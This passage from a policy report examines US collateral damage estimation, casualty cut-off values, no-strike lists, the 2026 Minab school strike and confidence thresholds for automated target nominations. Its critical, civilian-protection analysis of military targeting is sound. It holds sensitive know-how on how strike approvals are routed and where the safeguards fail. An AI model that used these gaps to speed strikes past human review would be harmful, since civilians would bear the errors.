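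Low ratings from the higher levels are harder to approve in a batch because they depend on conditions such as the weapon and fuze. A target rated low at level 3 for a small guided bomb with a delayed fuze may be rated high if the same bomb is set to explode on contact. The instruction also requires staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures used to reduce the harm. Briefing the commander on 200 targets with different weapons and fuzes would take up much of the time that batch approval was supposed to save.

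### An invented target, level by level

Suppose an enemy has hidden a rocket launcher in a concrete warehouse at the edge of a town. A four-storey block of flats stands 40 metres from the planned aimpoint. Intelligence has confirmed that the launcher is there, the rules of engagement allow the attack, and the warehouse has no civilian use. The US military does not publish its tables of radii, so every distance and population figure in this example is made up.

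At level 1, the radius for conventional weapons in general is 1,000 metres. Hundreds of homes are inside it, so the result is high. At level 2, the radius for guided weapons is 400 metres, and the result is still high.

For level 3 the planners choose a particular 500-pound bomb and a delayed fuze, so that the bomb explodes inside the warehouse and the concrete stops most of the fragments. The radius drops to 100 metres. The flats are still inside it, but no park or other outdoor gathering place is. The analyst can therefore go on to level 4, where the radius for this bomb and this type of building is 50 metres. The flats are 10 metres inside that, so the result is high again.

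Level 5 estimates the number of casualties in each affected building with this formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The block measures 100 feet by 50 and has four floors, which gives 20,000 square feet. The analyst judges that 30% of it, or 6,000 square feet, is inside the hazard area. A population table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The casualty factor, which can only be 1.0 or 0.25, is 0.25 here because the flats are entirely in the outer half of the 50-metre radius.

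The night estimate is 6 × 3 × 0.25 = 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to five. The day estimate is 6 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.5, rounded up to two. If the casualty cut-off value is three, the target is "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the cut-off is five, an attack is allowed at any hour. If it is zero, the target is "CDE 5 High" and the decision goes to a higher authority.

Small changes in the inputs can change the casualty estimate a lot. If the aimpoint were 24 metres from the flats instead of 40, part of the block would be in the inner half of the radius and the casualty factor would rise to 1.0. Even with the same share of the building affected, the night estimate would rise from five to 18. If the warehouse also stored flour and 12 civilians worked there by day, the analyst would have to count all 12, and the day estimate would rise to 14.

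### The level and the authority to approve

The level number shows how much analysis the staff needed to reach a result. It is related to risk because a target that is clear at level 1 is usually safer to attack than one that needs a casualty estimate. But it doesn't show whether an attack is lawful or which commander may approve it. The rules of engagement determine who may approve it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those rules and other orders from the Secretary of Defense or the President also set the limits on expected harm. If those leaders have set no limits, the regional commander may set them.

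"Low" is the more misleading part of the label because its meaning changes at level 5. At levels 1 to 4, it means that no civilian object is inside the relevant hazard area. At level 5, it means that expected casualties do not exceed the cut-off value, so with a cut-off of 20, a strike expected to harm 18 civilians would be "low". A rule that sent every low target to batch approval would include strikes that planners expected to kill or injure civilians. A safer rule would batch only CDE 1 Low and perhaps CDE 2 Low targets, and send every level 5 target to individual review.

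Even a CDE 1 Low estimate doesn't determine who should approve a strike, because the US system has a separate process for sensitive targets, Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR). A target is sensitive if the possible effects of attacking it are serious enough for the Secretary of Defense or the President to review. Every CDE 5 High target is sensitive, but so are some targets with low estimates. A target can qualify because a strike on it would have political consequences, might have effects across a border, or could cause flooding or release toxic chemicals. A batch scheme would need a separate trigger for such cases.

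The method also gives commanders some freedom to act against its result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that an estimate should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that it does not limit self-defence. The foreword to *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), published by the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), similarly presents the method as decision support and not as a restrictive framework. In either country, a routing rule that bound the staff to the CDE result would give that result more force than existing doctrine does.

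### Casualty cut-off values before and after 2018

Cut-off values directly linked the collateral damage estimate to the level of approval. These values included both deaths and injuries. If a target's estimate exceeded the cut-off, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told the trade publication Defense Daily in 2021 that the numbers came out of a dispute over a single strike. He said a Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, but a military lawyer stopped the attack because four unidentified people were standing near him. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that commanders would not have to argue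 each case with lawyers.

The limit was 30 at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied by target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Escalating a case did not always change the decision. Gersten, who later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. Austin, he said, told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have called only about strikes he thought easy to justify. Still, if the senior officer always agrees, escalation adds delay and a record of who decided, but little independent scrutiny.

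The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had removed them from doctrine because it did not find them "effective or useful". This report's earlier account of US approval, in which a command may set such a value, therefore describes the older system.

People who work on civilian protection disagreed about the loss. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a number forces planners to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less harm, though the article gives no figures. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the values had served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates compared with them. He said a wider programme of training, casualty tracking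 and investigation had replaced them.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected in particular to the zero limit. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument counts against a very low limit but is consistent with having a higher one.

If a batch scheme used a cut-off value, outsiders could check whether a command had followed it. But the cut-off would be blunt, because the same value would apply to both the missile launcher and the fuel lorry in the previous section unless the command set a different one for each class of target.

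In 2021 it was still unclear whether the Pentagon would bring the cut-off values back. The method has since been revised, and the Joint Targeting School cites a July 2024 edition, 3160.01E. The school still spends three hours on level 5 and trains students with a casualty worksheet. Its syllabus lists no cut-off value, so it is not publicly known what now separates "CDE 5 Low" from "CDE 5 High".

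### The Israeli order of 7 October 2023

Press reports about Israel show how much changing one number can alter which strikes need higher approval. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a New York Times report that the Israeli military issued a new order immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, allowing mid-ranking officers to authorise strikes on a wide range of military targets when up to 20 civilians were at risk. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped select or vet targets.

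Officers could previously risk five civilians, and on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same investigation. That summary also describes an earlier practice of striking only when no civilians would be hurt, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of five. The accounts agree that the new limit was much higher. It allowed forces to attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside.

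In a statement to the New York Times, the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. In a part of the statement quoted by the Jerusalem Post, it called the conflict "unprecedented" and said such conditions affected the choice of objectives and the ability to take feasible precautions. An unnamed senior officer said the leadership had believed that Israel faced an existential threat.

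The New York Times also reported that the military removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. For batch approval, a daily limit may matter more than a limit on each strike, because only a cumulative limit would make a commander consider the total. A force that may risk 20 civilians in each attack could stay within that limit 100 times and put 2,000 people at risk.

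Officers often used a crude statistical model to estimate how many civilians were at risk, based mainly on mobile-phone use instead of close surveillance of the building. Such a model may be wrong about a particular address even when it is right about the neighbourhood. If phone data suggest that a quarter of residents remain, some blocks may be empty while others are full of families sheltering together.

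From November 2023 the military tightened the rules and, among other changes, halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets. The limits remained far looser than before the war. These accounts describe a change in who could approve a strike with a given number of civilians near the target, but none describes officers approving targets in batches under the order. If a batch scheme defined low risk by that number, a commander could move thousands of targets out of individual review with one order.

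### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are open about the limits of the method. They warn that neither analysts nor commanders should take the values for ground truth, and that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Among the things the method does not cover are:

- passers-by, passing cars and other civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty
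- secondary explosions, such as ammunition or fuel that the strike sets off
- weapons that malfunction or go astray for unknown reasons
- changes a pilot or gunner makes to the planned delivery
- the marking or adjusting rounds that artillery fires to find its range
- cluster weapons and long-range artillery rounds beyond level 3

In the warehouse example, rockets stored beside the launcher could explode and bring down the flats, but the estimate would still be two by day and five by night. Ammunition stores, fuel lorries and loaded launchers all carry this risk, and they are plainly military equipment that a commander might want to approve as a class. A batch scheme could add a trigger for anything likely to explode or burn.

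Passers-by make collateral damage especially hard to estimate for targets on roads. A convoy in empty country may be rated low at every level until a bus comes the other way. Analysts can draw the radius around each house along a moving target's likely route and mark the stretches where the estimate would be high. This accounts for the houses but not for other traffic, so someone still has to look at the road just before the strike.

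The standard radii may also be too short for equipment in open desert, which otherwise looks like the best candidate for batch approval. The radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a weapon's effects can reach significantly further on flat, open land, and that deserts and hard soil may change them too. A wider margin would be easy to add where the nearest house is several kilometres away, and would matter most for targets that only just qualify.

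No formal estimate is required for tank guns and machine guns fired directly at a target, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the instruction describes as a degraded form carrying more risk. Software sorting nominations would have to treat the collateral damage level as unknown, not low, when an estimate is missing.

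The most important omission is the risk that the target has been misidentified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, misidentified targets cause most collateral damage incidents. They give no figures, so the share could be anything over half. A target must be positively identified before an estimate is made, but the analyst making the estimate only confirms that someone else has identified it. If that person was wrong, the estimate normally leaves out the people in the target, like the driver of the fruit lorry in the previous section. A trigger based on CDE results would therefore miss the most common cause of civilian harm given in the footnote, because an isolated target can be CDE 1 Low even when it is the wrong one.

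### Predicted and actual harm

No public study has compared a large set of US estimates with the harm that followed. A civilian-casualty study for the Joint Staff recommended such a check in 2010. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote that study and was later a researcher at the non-profit group CNA, also co-wrote a 2018 study which found that the check had still not been done. The formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to the 2018 study, as quoted by Defense Daily in January 2021. The radii have a firmer basis, in weapons tests, combat observations and physical models, but no one had tested whether a complete estimate, including the number of people present, predicts the result of a strike.

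Lewis and his co-author noted that overestimates of collateral damage would stop commanders from making strikes they could justify, while underestimates would hide deaths. Lewis told the publication that he saw a systematic problem with strikes on buildings, which killed civilians whom nobody had expected during approval. This is an expert's summary, not a measured rate, but it fits with how hard it is to see who is indoors.

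The Pentagon rejected the call for statistics. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that civilian casualties have many causes, including the enemy's conduct, so it was generally not practical to isolate the effect of a particular estimation tool. That is a reasonable objection to claiming that a tool has saved a certain number of lives, but a weaker reason not to compare predicted with actual casualties in a sample of strikes, as Lewis wanted.

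Such a comparison needs reliable counts of the dead, which are scarce. Garlasco said that investigations on the ground stopped in 2015 and that expected deaths are never checked against actual deaths. He also recalled using old census figures when he worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war. The 2015 instruction uses population tables for different building types by day and night, and lets staff replace them with recent observations. Either source can be badly wrong when people have fled or crowded together for shelter.

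One well-documented strike shows both problems, although it did not test the formal method. On 17 March 2017, US aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on two snipers in a building in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul. More than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there. In documents described by Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike said his staff had not made even an informal estimate before it. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

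Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the information sent to Central Command about the risk to civilians was contradictory. The investigating officer found that the general did not know about the people inside and would not have approved the strike if he had. But John Emery, a scholar who has written about casualty estimation, called the killing negligent and argued that heavy civilian casualties were foreseeable in urban fighting of this kind.

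A formal estimate might have led someone to look again at the building, but it would not have included the explosives. A sorting program given the same observation data would probably have recorded few civilians. Triggers for outdated observations and conflicting sources could have caught the case, but in close combat there might have been no time for the resulting review.

### Later editions and automated estimates

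3160.01C, the edition that followed the one the Pentagon released, is classified. Central Command confirmed to Defense Daily that it had used 3160.01C against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and described the method as a deliberate process carried out by trained analysts, not an algorithm. The Pentagon listed removing cut-off values among the lessons it had written into 3160.01C. Little else about its contents is public, and the July 2024 edition has superseded it.

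Analysts have used software for parts of collateral damage estimation for years. The main tool is Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation, or DCiDE, and a 2019 Air Force document described its use as mandatory. The Pentagon later built it into a broader program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which it says made estimation more streamlined and automated. Central Command said such systems need direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon has published no figures on whether either tool reduces civilian casualties.

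Training in 2026 still centres on people doing the analysis. The Joint Targeting School's course lasts five days and includes two exams, each with a pass mark of 80%. Students practise with DCiDE, but the lesson on automated estimation takes one hour, comes after the exams and is not tested. The school attributes this to limited software at some teaching sites, so the course is weak evidence of how far operational commands have automated the work.

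The timetable gives a rough idea of why a command might want more automation. Students have 11.5 hours for 28 practical exercises, or about 25 minutes each. At that pace, 1,000 nominations a day would keep about 17 analysts busy around the clock, and 5,000 would need more than 80. Experienced analysts are presumably faster, and a target that is clear at level 1 takes less time than one that needs a casualty estimate. Even so, the work would take up most of the time of the 20 reviewers in the earlier example, not counting the time needed to check identifications.

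A program can measure the distance from an aimpoint to every mapped building and compare it with a radius in a fraction of a second, so it could apply the level 1 distance check to thousands of nominations and repeat it whenever a target moved. Recognising that a shed is inhabited, or that a warehouse has civilian workers, is much harder to automate because it takes current images and intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if there is no sign of change, but a family can move into a farm building in one night. If the building is missing from the program's data, the hazard area will look empty and the target will pass the distance check.

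## Protected-site lists and what happens when they are out of date

US forces rely on the no-strike list to identify a building as a school, because a map can show the building without showing its use. Under the hybrid scheme, a nomination close to a listed site would go to individual review. This safeguard fails when the list is wrong, and a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 shows how long an error in military records can last.

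### How a place gets onto the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure for adding a place to the list in the same 2015 instruction that covers collateral damage estimation. Military units, intelligence agencies, other government departments and allies can all propose an entry, giving the place's name, function and coordinates, and preferably an outline of its perimeter. The intelligence centre responsible for that type of site checks the function. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) looks for database errors, such as two identification numbers for one building or coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. The regional commander then approves the list. A command may add a place before anyone has verified it, which the Joint Chiefs call prudent when the place is at risk.

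Protected places fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, food stores and most public utilities. The core of a no-strike list comes mainly from Category I and leaves out ordinary homes. A trigger based on that core alone could miss a target beside a block of flats, so the routing rule would still need to use the collateral damage estimate.

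Staffs build the no-strike list from the Modernized Integrated Database, which also supplies information on targets. Each site in the database has a numerical code for its function, and a search for certain codes, such as those for civilian schools, produces a first version of the list. This is efficient, but one wrong code can cause two errors. A school coded as a naval facility can appear in a search for targets and will not appear in a search for protected sites. Commands must compare the target list with the no-strike list whenever either changes, but they would find no conflict because the school would be only on the target list.

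### Dual-use sites and lost protection

For a dual-use site, such as a power station that supplies both a base and a town, the commander uses current intelligence to decide which function predominates, and the rules of engagement determine whether forces may attack. The command can remove the site from the no-strike list and note in the database that it is dual-use.

A routing rule that checked only the list would then treat the power station like any other cleared location. The rule would need a separate trigger for the remark, and that trigger would still miss a site whose civilian use nobody had recorded. Sending every known dual-use site to a reviewer should add little work, because each already needs a level 5 casualty estimate.

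A protected place can also lose its status entirely. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat it as a lawful target. A hospital loses its protection only after the enemy has ignored a warning that included, where appropriate, a reasonable time limit. The command normally has to record the site's new function, move it from the no-strike list to a target list, and log the date and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. Forces can skip the paperwork if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent.

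The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of the site after that. If it shows no sign of returning to its civilian function within 12 months, commands should work with the intelligence centres to remove the protected entry and leave only the military one. The centres should keep the removed entry under review, because otherwise a school that reopens in the second year may not be listed as protected in the database.

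These steps deal with civilian places that become military. A military building that becomes a school can be added to the list only through a new proposal, so somebody must notice the change and report it.

### A lookup and a distance check

A program could apply the trigger in two steps. It would first look up the nominated object and reject the nomination if the object was on the list. It would then measure the distance from the aimpoint to the nearest listed place and apply a rule such as:

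individual review if distance ≤ reach of the weapon's effects + possible error in the listed position

Suppose the weapon's effects reach 100 metres and a clinic stands 80 metres from the aimpoint. If the list has the clinic's correct coordinates, the nomination goes to a reviewer. If the list places the clinic 60 metres farther away than it is, the program measures 140 metres, and the nomination passes unless the rule allows for the error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates taken from coarser images are not accurate enough for automated tools.

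A clinic with no entry would also pass, just as an unmapped building does in a collateral damage estimate. When the program finds nothing, it cannot distinguish an area that an analyst searched and found clear from one that nobody searched. To separate the two cases, the database would have to record searches as well as protected places, including who examined an area, when, and with which images.

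US forces must check every target against the latest no-strike list before attacking. This protects against using an old copy of the list, but even the latest copy contains only the sites that somebody has reported.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The Guard is a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. According to Military Times, the school was less than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from a Guard naval installation.

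Satellite images show when the two became separate. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) says the walls and entrances were complete by 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media. This history is the best-established part of the case because outsiders can check it against commercial images.

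Casualty figures vary, and the first ones came from Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, but Reuters could not confirm this when it published Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that more than 150 had died, including at least 123 children. The Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that nobody independent of the Iranian government had confirmed the early totals.

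Zand also said the school taught the children of Guard naval personnel, which she saw as evidence that Iran uses civilians as shields. Even if she is right about the pupils, sailors' children are civilians. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, a school on a military base should have its own entry, and planners must assume it is in use as a school unless they confirm otherwise. A correct record would have protected the building even before the wall went up.

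The evidence that US forces carried out the strike is strong, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump earlier suggested that Iran was at fault, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

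### How the school became a target

The explanation of the error is less certain, because it comes from unnamed officials and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the military's records still classified the site as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Military Times cites a CNN report that US Central Command had based its coordinates on outdated DIA intelligence.

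Bloomberg reported in June that at least one analyst had noticed the change as early as 2019 and logged remarks in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The uncorrected classification suggests that the school had no protected entry of its own, though that is an inference.

None of these accounts shows that a commander approved the school in a batch. The officials said it went through the same multi-stage assessment as every other target, although Maven had cut the work on the target lists from hours to several minutes. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams examined the site. Their reviews were optional but had become routine until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the staff, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

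The case is therefore better evidence about the data a routing rule would use than about routing itself. A program using the same classification would have had no basis for stopping the nomination.

No published evidence shows that an AI model picked out the school, which was already classified as military in the records. But officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans for supplying stale information. These accounts can all be true if some people supplied a bad record and others assumed that the software would catch it.

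In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. It drew on a Bloomberg investigation whose findings closely match the Los Angeles Times account, so the two are probably based on the same interviews.

### Official findings so far

In the most serious public finding, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". This is the conclusion of investigators, not a court judgment. The Pentagon declined to comment.

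Hegseth announced the Pentagon's own investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that an intelligence review had also fallen behind.

Congress has mostly asked for information. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that Democratic senators had then asked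 for the findings within a week.

By October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completing it, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon called the investigation unfinished. In November, IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* relayed a CBS News report that Democrats intend to investigate the handling of the war once they control both houses in 2027.

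### What would have sent the school to a reviewer

A better distance check would not have helped if the school was missing from the list. The routing rule would have needed a trigger based on the quality of the record.

Existing US procedure offers a partial precedent for handling out-of-date lists, because it sets a 90-day limit on the age of images used for collateral damage estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the joint force commander waive the limit, up to 180 days, if there is no sign of change. At 90 days, a staff should get newer images or a waiver, and a routing rule could also flag the nomination and send it to a person.

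The 90-day limit applies only to images. A footnote to the instruction states that it does not set a standard for refreshing intelligence databases. A staff could comply by pairing last week's image with a ten-year-old record of the site's function. The waiver is also weak, because a database shows no sign of change if nobody has looked. Outdated imagery reportedly contributed to the Minab strike, but any clear image taken since 2018 should have shown the football pitch. Either the staff used a much older image or nobody recognised what a newer one showed.

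A more useful trigger would be the time since someone last confirmed the building's function. The reviewers' workload would depend on the time limit. In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 buildings in a day. Analysts last confirmed the function of 600 at dates spread evenly over the past year, 300 between one and five years ago, and 100 more than five years ago. Twenty reviewers are on duty around the clock.

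| Oldest confirmation allowed | Individual reviews | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 850 | 34 minutes |
| 1 year | 400 | 72 minutes |
| 5 years | 100 | nearly 5 hours |

The walls at Minab were at least eight years old, so even the five-year limit would have caught the school if nobody had wrongly reconfirmed its function in the meantime. The limit would not catch a school that opened last year. The five years must also run from the last actual check of the site's function, or a clerk who corrected a spelling in the record would restart the count.

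Another option is to require a second, independent source for the building's function. Suppose each source misses one changed building in ten. Both will miss one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if the second source copied its entry from the first. For Minab, the school's website or a new check of commercial images would have counted as independent. If 300 of the 1,000 buildings had only one source, this rule would send those 300 to reviewers, and analysts would have to search for a second source for all the others. An enemy could set up a false school website for a barracks, but this would only trigger a review, because the website would not put the barracks on the no-strike list.

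A rule could also send a nomination to a person whenever information is missing. At first, if the database did not record which areas analysts had searched, all 1,000 nominations would go to a person. The number would fall as staffs surveyed more ground. But this rule might have missed the school, because its record was filled in but wrong. It would have caught the error only if the record was required to include the date of the last confirmation and that date was blank.

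The simplest remedy for this error was to connect the two intelligence systems and escalate any site where an analyst's remarks contradicted the main record. If 20 of the 1,000 buildings had such remarks, that would mean 20 reviews. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

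Escalation would also have achieved little if the reviewer saw only the existing folder, which described a Guard facility. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed a recent image, the analyst's remarks or the school's website, and enough time to look at them.

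## Confidence thresholds and the errors they leave in the batch

Staff can use a map or a no-strike list to check what surrounds a target, but not whether the software recognised the target correctly. The proposed hybrid scheme relies on a threshold for the model's confidence score to check recognition. Computer scientists have studied such thresholds since 1970, mostly for civilian uses, and their work shows how to choose a threshold and what errors to expect among the cases that score above it.

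### Classification with a reject option

An ordinary classifier labels every picture it receives, however unclear, but one with a reject option can withhold the label and leave the case to a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe two reasons to withhold it. The case may be ambiguous, like a vehicle half covered by netting that could be a launcher or a lorry, or it may be novel, like a new enemy vehicle that resembles nothing in the training data.

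A low confidence score mainly identifies ambiguous pictures. A model can mislabel an unfamiliar object and still give it a high score, so detecting unfamiliar objects usually takes a separate test of how much a picture differs from the training data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats detecting ambiguity and detecting novelty as different goals and warns that linking them is not straightforward.

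Researchers judge a reject option by its coverage, the share of cases the classifier accepts, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. In a made-up test on 1,000 pictures, a classifier with a threshold of 0.80 might accept 900 and get 45 of them wrong, for 90% coverage and 5% selective risk. With a threshold of 0.95, it might accept 600 and get six wrong, for 60% coverage and 1% selective risk. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

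A staff can start by setting either the coverage or the acceptable error. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes methods that fix the coverage and minimise the error from methods that fix an acceptable error and maximise the coverage. A command with a set number of reviewers would tend to fix the coverage and accept the resulting error rate. A command that first set a limit on wrong approvals would have to find enough reviewers to meet it.

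Learning to defer, a more recent approach that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes account of the person who receives the case. The software learns where the human expert tends to be right and hands over the cases that person is likely to judge better than it would. If analysts are good at spotting decoys but poor at reading thermal images, it would send them the suspected decoys and fewer of the thermal images. Training requires records of past human decisions and the right answers, and a command may have few confirmed answers for targets it has already destroyed.

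### Deriving the threshold

The basic rule for choosing a threshold, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, compares the expected harm of a mistake with the burden of handing over the case. For targeting, p is the chance that a nomination is right, H is the harm of a wrongful strike, and c is the burden of a review, including any delay. We assume for now that the reviewer catches every error.

If nobody reviews the nomination, the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If somebody does, the cost is c. Skipping the review therefore pays only when

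(1 − p) × H < c, or p > 1 − c/H

With a threshold of 0.9, c/H is 0.1, so the command is treating one wrongful strike as no worse than ten reviews. The number of reviews rises quickly as the threshold nears 1.

| Threshold | Reviews that equal one wrongful strike | Analyst time, at ten minutes a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 17 hours |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 167 hours |

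Almost everyone would say that killing a family by mistake is worse than losing 100 minutes of an analyst's time, so a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if delay itself does great harm. Suppose a ten-minute review gives a rocket launcher a 5% chance to fire a salvo that would kill ten people. The delay then causes about 0.5 expected deaths. If a wrongful strike would kill five civilians, the threshold is about 0.9. For a fuel lorry that will stay parked all night, delay does almost no harm, so the threshold should be close to 1.

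One threshold for all nominations is therefore hard to defend. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case, which would allow a lower threshold for a launcher about to fire than for a parked lorry. H also varies. It includes the people in the misidentified target and any bystanders, so it is larger beside a block of flats. The triggers for nearby civilians and protected sites roughly account for a high H, while the confidence trigger deals with a low p.

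To apply the rule, the software only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Even so, the task is difficult because, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out, nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, and the error costs are usually unknown too.

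Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a fraction d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(d × H). A threshold of 0.9 falls to 0.875 when d is 0.8 and to 0.5 when d is 0.2, because review achieves less when reviewers catch fewer errors. A threshold of 0.5 does not justify striking a target at 50% confidence, because the formula compares only approval without review and approval after it. A commander can also hold the nomination or drop it.

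The comparison resembles Wolf's test of whether a precaution is feasible, but the rules on doubt and on indiscriminate attacks set a minimum that cannot be lowered to save reviewers' time. Chow's rule can help decide who examines a nomination, but not whether an attack would be lawful.

### Calibration and changed conditions

The formula works only if p is the actual probability that a nomination is correct. A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 180 of 200 nominations scored 0.9 are correct. If only 140 are correct, the true probability is 0.7, and the staff is treating a wrongful strike as equivalent to about three reviews when it meant to treat it as equivalent to ten.

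Good sorting requires wrong nominations to score lower than right ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. If 94% of nominations are right, a model that scores each one 0.94 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which 6% are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested temperature scaling, a common correction that makes scores more or less extreme, on a standard set of pictures. It greatly improved calibration but did not bring the classifier closer to ideal sorting, while methods that changed the order of the cases did improve sorting.

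Engineers can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a stated limit with high probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that does this by testing the classifier on cases with known answers and calculating a statistical margin. The samples need to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted nominations are wrong, staff would have to check about 300 and find no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) instead obtains error guarantees through conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers to decide how much certainty to require of new ones.

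These guarantees depend on new cases resembling the test cases. In war, smoke, snow, rubble or a different sensor can make them differ, and the enemy deliberately makes them differ with camouflage and decoys.

The closest recent evidence comes from satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models under changed conditions and checked whether setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions made the rest more accurate. The benefit shrank to zero as the changes became more severe. For the most overconfident models it turned negative, because the predictions set aside were right more often than those kept. On average across 15 models, 9.9% of the test samples were confident errors of the kind the study tracked. The rate was higher for models first trained on satellite and similar images (14%) than for those first trained on ordinary photographs (6%).

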